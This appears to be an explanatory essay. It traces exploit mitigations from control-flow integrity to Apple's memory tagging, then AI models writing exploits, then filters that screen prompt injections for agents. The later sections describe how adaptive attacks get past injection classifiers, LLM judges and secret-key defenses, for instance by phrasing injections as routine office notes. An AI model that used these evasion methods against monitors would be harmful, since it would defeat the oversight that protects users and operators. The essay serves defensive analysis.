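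Control-flow integrity starts with a control-flow graph, a map of every jump the program might legitimately make. Most jumps have a fixed destination, so a tool can verify them before the program runs. The others, including returns and calls through function pointers (stored addresses of functions), take their destination from memory while the program runs. The tool puts a label at each permitted destination and a check before each of these jumps. If the destination has the wrong label, the program stops.

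Abadi and colleagues gave the example of a sorting function that receives the address of a comparison function, either "less than" or "greater than". Both comparison functions have the label 17, and the sorting function checks for 17 before it calls either one. The check fails if an attacker replaces the stored address with that of a gadget, but it passes if the attacker swaps one comparison function for the other.

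The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the labels appear nowhere else in the code, the program can't overwrite its own code, and it can't run data as code. CFI therefore needs non-executable memory. Abadi and colleagues proved for a simplified machine that execution never leaves the control-flow graph if these assumptions hold.

A fixed graph can't record which part of a program called a function most recently, so if two parts call the same function, the graph must allow returns to either. Abadi and colleagues therefore added a shadow stack, a protected copy of the return addresses that ensures each function returns to its actual caller.

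Abadi and colleagues adapted a suite of 18 overflow tests for Windows, and CFI stopped every attack in it. They also studied well-known exploits by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped all of them except the Nimda worm and some similar attacks, which used badly parsed input to make a program launch a dangerous command without an illegal jump. They acknowledged that CFI does not prevent attacks that stay within the program's control-flow graph.

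### Why practical versions were coarser

With CFI, benchmark programs took 16% longer to run on average and 45% longer in the worst case. Adding the shadow stack raised the average to 21%. In *Out Of Control* (2014), Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues named this overhead as one of two obstacles to deployment. The other was that many versions of CFI needed source code or debugging information, which companies rarely release for commercial software.

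Without that information, it is hard to work out a complete graph. A missing entry is also more disruptive than an unnecessary one, because the program stops when it makes a legitimate jump that the graph lacks. Designers therefore merged labels. The bin-CFI system used two, and CCFIR used three. With so few labels, an ordinary return could go to the instruction after almost any call in the program. Abadi and colleagues had suggested one or two labels as a fallback that would still provide "significant guarantees".

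These coarse rules blocked more than 98% of the places an attacker could otherwise jump to. To test whether the rest were enough for an attack, Göktaş and colleagues rebuilt a prize-winning Internet Explorer 8 exploit so that every jump obeyed CCFIR's rules, the strictest they examined. The exploit still worked with non-executable memory and address randomization switched on. In *Stitching the Gadgets* (2014), Davi, Lehmann and colleagues also rewrote existing exploits to get past coarse CFI, even under its strictest policies.

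Defenses that assumed an approximate control-flow graph would be good enough failed. In *Losing Control* (2015), Conti, Crane and colleagues attributed the failure to coarse policies that allowed jumps the original program never makes.

The percentage of blocked destinations was also a poor measure of security. In *Control-Flow Bending* (2015), Carlini, Barresi and colleagues applied a coarse policy to a tiny test program and its libraries. The number of gadgets an attacker could legally reach fell from 128,929 to 1,462, but their attack needed only five. Similarly, the value of a filter that blocks 99% of known injections depends on what an attacker can do with the other 1%.

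### Attacks that obey the graph

Carlini and colleagues then asked whether a perfect graph would have solved the problem. They defined an ideal policy that permits a jump only if some normal run of the program makes it. They knew of no way to implement this policy, so they checked by hand that every jump in their attacks also occurred in normal use.

"Control-Flow Bending: On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity" showed that powerful attacks were still possible in five of the six programs tested. The technique is called control-flow bending because the attacker redirects the program, but only along routes that its control-flow graph permits. The attacks disproved the implicit assumption behind CFI that an attacker must leave the graph to do serious harm. In the sixth program, the Apache web server, CFI made the particular flaw examined unexploitable.

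With the shadow stack, the researchers could no longer run arbitrary code in three of the six programs. For two of the six, they had been unable to reproduce the original exploit and had assumed that an attacker could write to memory. The results for those two therefore show what CFI would permit after a serious flaw rather than a complete attack.

The protection CFI gave depended on what the program was built to do. In the web server nginx, only a master process starts other programs, and the code that handles visitors' requests cannot legally reach the code that does this. With CFI and a shadow stack, an attacker could still read the server's memory but apparently could not launch a program. The program smbclient exists to pass a user's commands to a remote file server. An attacker who controlled its memory could issue any command the user could, so CFI gave almost no protection. An agent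 with broad access to email and files is more like smbclient, because many of the actions an attacker would want are part of its job.

In the same year, researchers introduced another technique, Counterfeit Object-Oriented Programming (COOP), which uses complete functions as gadgets, according to a talk summary from the Chaos Computer Club (2015). Coarse CFI forces an attacker to enter functions at the beginning, but Jacobs and colleagues report that attackers can still build many exploits by combining whole functions. Coarse CFI's designers assumed that the restriction would leave too little to build an attack from, but many C++ programs contain large numbers of small functions.

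### Attacks that change only data

Control-flow bending and COOP can still change a stored code address, as long as the new address is permitted. A data-only attack leaves code addresses unchanged and alters other data that the program uses to make decisions, such as a record of whether the user is an administrator. The PaX project had listed this kind of attack when it designed its version of non-executable memory, and researchers had demonstrated it on real programs by 2005, the year of Abadi's paper. In one well-known case, changing a single stored user number gave an attacker administrator privileges on a file server.

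*Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) showed that such attacks can let an attacker run a program of their own. These attacks had previously seemed able only to change a setting or leak a secret, much as return-to-libc had seemed limited until Shacham's work. The technique uses operations that the program already performs, such as adding or copying numbers, and a loop that repeats them. Because the attacker controls the data, each pass through the loop can do a different piece of the attacker's work, while every jump remains one that the graph allows.

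Hu and colleagues found the operations needed for arbitrary computation in eight of nine programs, and confirmed that an attacker could combine these operations into a Turing-complete attack in two of them. They also built three complete attacks that worked despite non-executable memory and address randomization. One bypassed randomization without sending any addresses back to the attacker. Another turned a server into a bot that took remote commands. The third changed memory permissions to get around a version of CFI that stored its records in read-only memory.

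The researchers assembled these attacks partly by hand, because software could find the individual operations but there were too many possible combinations to search. One attack required more than 700 interactions with the target program.

Non-executable memory led attackers to reuse a program's existing code instead of injecting their own. Control-flow integrity then limited them to legal jumps, but they could often still get what they wanted by changing the data that determines which legal path a program takes. An agent restricted to approved tools has a similar weakness, because a malicious document may still influence which tool the agent uses and what information it passes to that tool.

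Data-flow integrity, proposed in 2006, checks a program's use of data against a graph computed in advance, somewhat as CFI checks jumps. Information-flow controls for agents likewise track where data came from and restrict where it can go. In ordinary software, slowdowns have been an obstacle to protecting all data. SoftBound, which stops pointers from reaching outside the objects they belong to, slowed programs by 67%, according to Carlini and colleagues.

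### CFI in current software

In 2005, Abadi and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect hardware support for CFI soon. Intel has since added shadow stacks and a check on indirect jumps to its processors, under the name Control-flow Enforcement Technology. Shadow stacks were the part of the original CFI design that mattered most in the tests by Carlini and colleagues.

Checks on other jumps vary more. Windows' Control Flow Guard is still coarse, since it lets an indirect call go to any valid function entry point. The LLVM compiler has a finer version that also requires the function to have the expected types of inputs and output. *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues, 2025) reports that Android and Windows have adopted CFI but that its use on Linux and in open-source browsers remains limited. One reason is that CFI can break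 working programs, for instance when old code calls a function in a way that doesn't quite match its declared type.

Houy and colleagues tested LLVM's seven CFI variants against public exploits for four recent vulnerabilities. One variant, which checks calls through function pointers, stopped the exploits for a heap overflow in the Linux administration tool sudo and a stack overflow in the speech synthesizer eSpeak-NG. The other six stopped neither. No variant stopped the exploits for the media toolkit Bento4 or the XML library libxmljs, but those exploits only crashed the program, which CFI isn't designed to prevent.

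Four cases are too few to estimate how often CFI works. LLVM also can't add checks to code that a program generates while running, so the researchers excluded such code, which ruled out almost all of the browser type-confusion flaws they had found. They noted that a different exploit might still work against the two blocked vulnerabilities. Their results do show that CFI can make an existing exploit useless, so the attacker has to spend time on a new one.

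### When two sound defenses leave a gap

Jacobs and colleagues argue that even correctly implemented mitigations often fail because their designs rely on assumptions about deployment, the attacker or interactions with other components that don't fully hold. They call this susceptibility to failure "fragility."

To test for fragility, the researchers represent attacker capabilities as a graph, in which an exploit is a path from one capability to the next. A defense removes some of the connections. Software then starts from the capabilities any attacker has and follows the remaining connections to check whether a harmful goal can still be reached. The researchers mapped 40 representative defenses, including what each one assumes other defenses already prevent.

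The clearest example combines CFI with Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Companies often rewrite a C or C++ program in Rust one part at a time. The remaining C code can still corrupt a function pointer, but CFI checks the pointer before that code uses it. Ordinary Rust code doesn't make this check, because it assumes every pointer it receives is valid. If the C code corrupts a pointer that the Rust code later uses, neither defense detects the corruption. Other researchers had already demonstrated this attack, and the same path also appeared in the model, even with one of the strongest forms of CFI in use.

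Adding defenses to the C code does not easily close the gap. In the model, 55 minimal combinations of defenses would block every modeled attack on C or C++ code alone, but only four of them remained secure when that code shared pointers with Rust. Those four prevent a pointer from ever becoming invalid, whereas most of the others check it only when the program uses it, which is too late if the Rust code uses it first.

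A defense can also fail when engineers move it to different hardware. Many graphics processors don't prevent programs from overwriting their code or running data as code. Those two protections are among the three assumptions that Abadi and colleagues listed for CFI in 2005. In the model, CFI and every other defense against hijacked jumps became fragile without them, because an attacker could change the code directly.

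The model includes only attacks that researchers already know about. It also treats a connection as either blocked or open, so it can fail to distinguish coarse CFI from precise CFI, although the 2014 attacks succeeded because coarse CFI blocked too little. Jacobs and colleagues leave such weaknesses to practical testing.

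## What mitigations did to attackers' costs

Attackers can bypass non-executable memory, canaries, address randomization and control-flow integrity, but this takes skill, time and often a second flaw. If the extra effort deters some attackers, it should change how many flaws attackers exploit, what they pay for exploits and which targets they choose.

### Exploited flaws at Microsoft

According to Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited*, the number of remote-code-execution flaws in the company's products with known exploits fell from 70 in 2010 to 20 in 2013. These flaws let an outsider run their own code on someone else's computer. Microsoft thought DEP and address randomization were a likely cause of the fall because they make reliable exploits harder and more expensive to develop. It also credited faster updating and changes in the market for exploits.

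Microsoft's breakdown by date allows a rough test of these explanations. The figure of 17 below is the 2010 total minus the other two categories.

| When the first known exploit appeared | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Before a patch was available | 17 | 13 |
| Within 30 days after the patch | 42 | 6 |
| More than 30 days after the patch | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 70 | 20 |

Flaws that attackers first exploited after Microsoft had released a patch account for 46 of the 50 flaws in the decline. DEP and address randomization make an exploit harder to write whether or not a patch exists. If they had been the only cause, exploits that came before the patch should have fallen about as steeply as those that came after, but they fell by only about a quarter. Faster patching fits this pattern better, since an exploit for a patched flaw is worth less when fewer computers still lack the patch.

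However, mitigations could have produced the same pattern by driving out attackers with less money and skill. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw already took both, so the people who did it could probably bear higher costs more easily than attackers who waited for a patch and worked backward from it. Some of the fall may also be due to exploits that nobody noticed. Of the 16 flaws Microsoft studied that were exploited between January 2012 and February 2014, attackers first used nine against specific targets, where an exploit is less likely to be caught. The 70% fall is therefore better read as the combined effect of several changes, not of mitigations alone.

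The decline continued after 2013. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reports on a 2019 talk in which Matt Miller, a Microsoft security engineer, said the number of exploited flaws had fallen steadily since 2010 even though Microsoft was fixing more flaws every year. A shortage of flaws therefore can't explain the fall. Memory corruption also remained common, with Microsoft (2019) putting memory-safety errors at about 70% of the flaws it catalogued each year. The abstract for another of Miller's talks, *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019), describes a shift from easily exploited stack overflows to "complex-and-expensive chains of multiple exploits".

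PortSwigger also credits mitigations with the decline of worms such as Nimda and Sasser, which spread between computers by themselves. But it includes among the causes the firewall that Windows XP began turning on by default. Neither DEP nor address randomization would have stopped Nimda, because it made no illegal jump.

### Where attackers went instead

Miller (2020) concluded that exploiting Microsoft's systems software had become more expensive and that many attackers had switched to methods with a better return, such as phishing for passwords. If they switched because exploits had become too expensive, that is evidence that mitigations worked on the software they protected, but if phishing had simply become more profitable, exploitation would have fallen anyway. Miller favored the first explanation but gave no figures for what either method cost or earned. In both cases victims may have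 lost as much as before, because mitigations such as canaries don't prevent phishing.

Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. It reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 across all vendors. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, higher than in earlier years, so attackers as a whole can evidently still afford zero-days.

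But attackers now use zero-days on different products. Browsers, which have some of the strongest mitigations, accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, a historic low after heavy exploitation in 2021 and 2022. Business software and equipment accounted for 48%, a record. About half of that share was security and networking equipment, much of which can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders. Attackers often got into business products through flaws that let them inject commands, which gave them reliable control "without the complexity of memory corruption exploits". Memory corruption accounted for only about 35% of the year's zero-days.

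Charrier and colleagues took the browser figures as a sign that hardening works, but warned that some browser exploits may have gone undetected because attackers have also become better at hiding. Even if hardening explains the whole change, it protected browsers without reducing the total.

A count of flaws can also rise because attacks have become harder. Google counted 17 zero-days in mobile devices in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. The count rebounded partly because several attacks found in 2025 needed three or more flaws to reach their goal. Other attackers needed fewer flaws because they sought less access, such as control of a single app instead of the whole phone.

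### What an exploit costs

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (September 2025), which describes a new iPhone defense, puts the cost of the exploit chains used by mercenary spyware at "millions of dollars". A chain combines several exploits, each of which gets the attacker past another layer of protection. Apple says it has never seen a successful, widespread malware attack on iPhones, and that the only system-level attacks it observes come from this spyware, which targets a small number of people.

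Exploit prices reflect demand as well as difficulty, so high prices don't prove that mitigations raised them. Microsoft argued in its account of the 2010–2013 figures that exploits had come to cost more to develop and that, at the same time, undisclosed ones had become more valuable, which gave their developers a reason to sell them secretly instead of letting the flaws become known.

Mitigations helped turn exploitation into a specialist trade, but specialists can also spread the cost of developing a chain across many customers. Spyware companies can sell the use of one chain to several governments, even if none of them could have built it. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to these companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

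### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple built Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) to make spyware chains much more expensive to develop and maintain. It comes with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air and protects the kernel (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 processes.

Its central mechanism is memory tagging. The system gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a program has to present the right tag whenever it reads or writes the block. If the tag is wrong, the processor denies the access and the system can end the program. Neighboring blocks have different tags, so an overflow between them causes a mismatch. When the system reuses a freed block, it changes the tag, so an old pointer to that block stops working.

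Unlike control-flow integrity, tagging tries to stop the corruption itself, so it should also hinder data-only attacks.

The chip designer Arm published the first version of this scheme in 2019, mainly as a tool for finding bugs. Apple considered it too weak a defense. In one mode, it reported a mismatch only after a delay, giving an attacker time to act. The processor also didn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could direct an overflow there. Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version and implemented it so that the processor checks every tagged access immediately.

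Checking tags takes time, so Apple uses them only where faster protection isn't enough. Its memory allocators, which hand out blocks of memory, already keep different types of data on separate 16-kilobyte pages. Tags then separate the smaller blocks within each group. Apple reports that this keeps the slowdown minimal.

Tags are secrets, so they can leak, as canaries and randomized addresses can. Researchers had already extracted tags on Google's Pixel phones by exploiting speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed and leaves measurable traces. Apple designed its chips so that tags don't influence speculation, and its software frequently reseeds the generator that picks the tags.

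From 2020 to 2025, Apple's own team of attackers tested Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), first on paper, then in simulation, and finally on prototype hardware. The team tried to adapt exploit chains from real spyware to work against MIE. Apple charted six of these chains, and MIE broke all six. An attacker can normally replace a blocked bug with another, but so many steps failed that the team could not repair any of the chains this way.

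Apple acknowledged that old chains are a weak test of a new defense, so the team also chose recent flaws that seemed most likely to survive MIE and listed every way to exploit them. The few effects that remained were unreliable. Apple concluded that MIE would make chains "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain". This is a prediction by the company that built the defense, and Apple gave no estimate of the increase in expense.

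### Calif's exploit and the public challenge

In May 2026, the small security company Calif announced the first public exploit to corrupt the macOS kernel's memory on a Mac with MIE. A Calif researcher found the bugs on April 25, and the team had a working exploit by May 1. The exploit gave an ordinary user full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. It was a data-only attack, so tagging had not ruled out that kind of attack either.

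Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organizations, helped find the bugs and assisted throughout exploit development. Calif said the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past a defense as new as MIE still required human experts.

Calif's exploit differed from the attacks Apple had tested. Its attacker already had an account on the Mac, while spyware has to get into an iPhone from outside before it can attack the kernel. The exploit therefore doesn't refute Apple's prediction about the cost of full spyware chains, but it shows that skilled people with a strong model can complete one difficult stage of an attack in less than a week.

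Comparing that week with the five years Apple spent on MIE is a poor way to judge the defense, because Apple could fix the bugs that Calif used while MIE went on protecting against others. A better measure would be how often attackers find bugs powerful enough to survive it. Calif expects AI to find more of these bugs.

Apple fixed the bugs in macOS 26.6. In *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published in July, Calif said that getting from discovery to a polished exploit took about five days. Calif also disclosed the two bugs and invited others to build their own exploit before it presented its solution at the Black Hat security conference on August 5.

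Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, gave the challenge to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The agent worked for 43 hours over five days, mostly on a virtual machine, and gained partial access to the kernel's memory but not full control. The main obstacle was finding one address in randomized memory. The agent's own report attributes the difficulty partly to the virtual machine, where the bug leaked less useful data than it would on a busy physical computer.

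The agent had an advantage because it received the bugs, while Calif had to find them. But it used a different model, and Suiche reviewed its work without steering the technical choices. One unfinished attempt can't show which of these differences mattered most.

### AI and the labor of writing exploits

For most of their history, mitigations created extra work that a person had to do. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that work a model could take over. They had Anthropic's models try to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs scripts from web pages. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

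The test target imitated the Firefox process that handles web content, but without its usual sandbox or the browser's other layered protections. The 181 exploits therefore show that the model could carry out the first stage of a browser attack. An attacker would still need to escape the sandbox to take over a real user's computer.

Anthropic also tested complete systems with their usual defenses on. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and, within hours and without human help, wrote an exploit that used return-oriented programming to give an outsider full control of a server. The usual defenses were missing there, since the compiler had put no canary in the vulnerable function and FreeBSD doesn't randomize its kernel's address.

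Linux was harder to exploit. The model found many kernel flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defense. The model was much more successful with attacks by someone who already had an account on the machine, and wrote nearly a dozen that each combined two to four flaws.

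The researchers gave costs for two exploits of older, already patched Linux flaws. One took half a day and under $1,000 in model fees, and the other took less than a day and under $2,000. They say such work had historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. Both exploits needed a permission that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users. The researchers chose both from the model's successes, which made up more than half of its 40 attempts. If failures cost about as much as successes, counting them would at most double the cost per working exploit.

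*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results on two new benchmarks. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 patched flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome's JavaScript engine V8 and open-source projects. With optional protections turned off and two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

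ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8 with the engine's sandbox left on. The sandbox isolates the memory that holds a page's script objects, to keep corruption there from spreading to the rest of the process. It had held against earlier models, but Mythos Preview gained full control of the process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model that Cheng and colleagues ran in the standard setup did so for any flaw, though some could corrupt memory inside the sandbox.

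The difference between these two scores doesn't measure how much a sandbox hinders attackers, because the benchmarks use different flaws and limits. Running the same ExploitGym tasks with and without protections would measure this more directly, and the benchmark allows it.

Not every attacker has access to such a model. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 gained full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models in the comparison averaged 20. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months.

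### Friction and hard barriers

In a passage on the Linux kernel, Carlini and colleagues warn that mitigations that rely mainly on "friction rather than hard barriers" may become much weaker against attackers who use AI, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and at scale. They name non-executable memory and randomization of the kernel's address as hard barriers that remain important. The post's closing advice to defenders is mainly to patch faster and use models to find and fix flaws.

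Address randomization is an odd example of a hard barrier because it depends on a secret, and the same post describes Mythos Preview getting past it by finding a second flaw that revealed the kernel's address. Non-executable memory didn't prevent the FreeBSD attack either. The distinction between friction and hard barriers works better if it is based on what the attacker needs. Overcoming friction takes hours of work, which a model can do cheaply. Getting past randomization usually requires another flaw, and more work doesn't help if no suitable flaw is within reach.

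The Linux results fit this reading. Someone with an account on the machine can reach far more of the kernel than an outsider, so the model had more flaws to combine. But models also make flaws easier to find, so even a hard barrier gets weaker if the software still contains many flaws.

Defenders can use the same models to reduce that supply. Anthropic's product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* says that in a single Firefox release in April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, more than 20 times its monthly average.

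### Languages that remove the flaw

Memory-safe languages prevent programmers from writing most of these flaws. Rust, for example, rejects many unsafe uses of pointers before a program runs and stops the program if it tries to read or write past the end of an array. Google has increasingly used Rust instead of C and C++ for new Android code. According to The Hacker News (2025), Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024.

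Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and it was caught before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++.

The exact ratio is uncertain because it is based on a single Rust flaw, and people have had much longer to find errors in the older code. But even if 50 more flaws like it were hidden in the Rust code, the density would be about 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the density in C and C++.

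Mitigations usually slow programs down or make them harder to build, but Vander Stoep found that Rust made development easier. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size.

Rust code still needs mitigations. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can handle pointers directly, as some low-level work requires. Mythos Preview found a memory-corruption flaw in an unsafe section of another product written in a memory-safe language, but couldn't build a working exploit for it. Android's one known Rust flaw would have been impossible to exploit on many phones because the memory allocator surrounds large blocks with pages that no program can access.

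Fewer flaws also make the remaining mitigations more effective. Vander Stoep points out that attackers combine memory-safety flaws to get past defenses, including those built to stop memory corruption. An attacker who needs two or three flaws for one exploit will struggle much more in code that has almost none, however cheap the labor has become.

Replacing old code is slow, and Google's strategy focuses on new code instead. Rust also doesn't prevent command injection, faulty login checks or other errors that don't involve memory. Such errors made up roughly 65% of the zero-days Google counted in 2025.

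## Filters and classifiers that screen what an agent reads

Language models have no equivalent of Rust so far, so agent developers rely on mitigations. The easiest one to add is a filter, because it requires no changes to the agent or its model.

### How a filter decides

When a tool returns something, such as an email or a web page, the harness passes it to the filter before the agent reads it. Most filters are classifiers, small language models that developers train on examples of attacks and harmless text. The classifier gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how much it resembles an attack. If the score is above a threshold, often 0.5, the harness either drops the text or stops the task and asks a person what to do. Classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once, so they process long documents in pieces.

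Some developers instead use an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model that is asked whether the text is meant to redirect the agent. It costs more to run, but it can take the user's request into account, which most classifiers can't. A third option is a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity instead of the text. One probe, TaskTracker, compares that activity before and after the model reads outside content to detect whether the model has drifted from its task.

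A filter also has to check the text that contains the attack. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested filters on agents that save notes for later sessions. Two of the filters checked only what the user typed, so they missed a malicious instruction in a document the agent retrieved. Two others, a classifier built from only 60 examples and a small LLM judge, checked the document, but it looked like a company compliance memo and neither flagged it. Three leading commercial models flagged the same document when Leong used them as judges.

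Lowering a filter's threshold for flagging text catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Existing filters vary widely on both measures. In tests reported in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one classifier caught only 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless text, while another caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless text. An LLM judge caught from 11% to 93% of indirect injections depending on how the researchers worded its instructions, and its false alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%.

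### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents read a million items, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items will flag 90 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless items. A reviewer would see about 111 false alarms for every attack, and would probably soon stop reading the alerts closely.

The filter's false-alarm rate has to fall. At 0.01%, it would flag about 100 harmless items, roughly one for each attack. Catching more attacks would hardly help alone, since a filter that caught all 100 would still raise 9,999 false alarms.

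False alarms also add up within a task, because an agent usually reads several items to complete it. If each item has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a task that requires reading 20 items has an 18% chance of at least one.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 filters on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for evaluating agents. PIGuard, a publicly available classifier, flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results at its default threshold, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. For example, it flagged a short message confirming a password update.

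Liu then adjusted each filter's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless items. At that setting, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs. The best filter on the agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on the kind of text that agents read. It caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections and all of those in a set of customer-service tasks, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. Its default threshold produced almost no false alarms on AgentDojo or the customer-service tasks.

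Good filters for agents therefore exist, at least against attacks that haven't been tuned to evade them. Liu tested only untuned attacks and treats the detection rates as upper bounds. False-alarm rates are easier to trust because a company can measure them by running the filter on its own traffic, whereas it can't measure how well the filter will detect attacks that nobody has written yet.

### Whether layers multiply

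Developers often stack several filters. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the same wording gets past all three, together they still miss close to 10%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often real checks miss the same dangerous actions. The checks examined 560 actions that an agent might propose, rather than content it had read, but combined miss rates are calculated the same way for both. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions and an LLM judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. With two LLM judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent errors.

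The rules search for patterns in the text while the judges interpret it, which would explain why they fail on different actions. Yang could not determine how far the two judges shared a weakness and how far some actions were harder to recognize. Nobody was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. Participants had to write an email that got past the defenses and made the assistant send a message its user hadn't requested. They knew which defenses they faced, received feedback on every attempt and were not penalized for failing.

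The researchers later ran the filters on all 25,323 submissions from the first round that had made the assistant use its email tool, including those that a filter had caught. Microsoft's text classifier missed 39.6% of them, TaskTracker missed 23.9% with an older model and 11.9% with a newer one, and an LLM judge missed 0.6%. Multiplying these rates gives the result to expect from independent errors, which can be compared with what the combinations actually missed:

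| Combination | Missed if errors were independent | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and older TaskTracker | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Older and newer TaskTracker | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Text classifier and both TaskTrackers | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| All of these and the LLM judge | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The text classifier and the older TaskTracker missed attacks almost independently of each other, but the misses of two versions of TaskTracker were far from independent. Together, the four filters missed about 30 times as many attacks as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict, but only a third as many as the LLM judge missed alone.

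In most stages of that contest, participants faced one defense at a time. An attacker who faces a stack can search for a single text that gets past every layer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested this with jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce harmful content that it should refuse. The tests used Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old open model. A stack of six weaker safeguards let through 57.3% of attempts, while the best of the six let through 64.7% on its own. From attacks on each safeguard separately, the researchers had estimated 47.3% for the stack. None of the four pairs they also tested did better than its stronger member.

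Adding a seventh safeguard, a large guard model that classifies prompts and responses, greatly changed the result. The full stack let through about 2% of attempts. The guard model alone let through 3%, so the other six layers added little or no protection beyond it. They also raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 26% to 83%.

The guard model's 3% also depended on the attack method. The guard let through 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed had another language model rewrite the request, even though this method made only about a thirtieth as many attempts.

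### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published the most extensive test of these defenses, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

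They used four kinds of attacker. The first used a model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would help the attack. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, rewarding it when an attempt came closer to success. The third was a search program that kept the most promising attempts and had a language model vary them. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. All four repeatedly proposed an attack, saw how well it worked and improved it. Most success rates below are the share of test scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded, not the share of individual attempts that did.

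Three of the defenses only changed the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks outside content to separate it from trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two in as few as 1% of scenarios, but the search program succeeded in over 95% against each. The third defense was a prompt optimized to resist jailbreaks, and 96% to 98% of attacks succeeded against it. Three other defenses trained the model to resist attacks, which still succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases.

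Four of the defenses were filters. The search program used each filter's score to guide its next attempt. It reached its goal in at least 90% of scenarios against filters from Protect AI, Meta and Google when they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter reading them out of context could not have flagged them without also flagging a lot of ordinary text.

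Nasr and colleagues also reported that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. They gave no success rates for the combinations, so it is unclear how much harder combining filters made the attacks.

People did better than the search program. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favors the humans as a group, since many people worked on each scenario and the program ran only once. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

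### Defenses that keep a secret

Data Sentinel and MELON are closer to stack canaries than ordinary filters are, because they have a secret to protect. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably diverted it, so the defense flags the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside content probably caused it.

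Attackers can defeat a canary by learning its value, but Nasr and colleagues did not need to learn Data Sentinel's key to bypass it in every case they tested. Their attacks changed how the agent interpreted its task but left the separate model able to repeat the key, much as a memory write can reach the return address without touching the canary.

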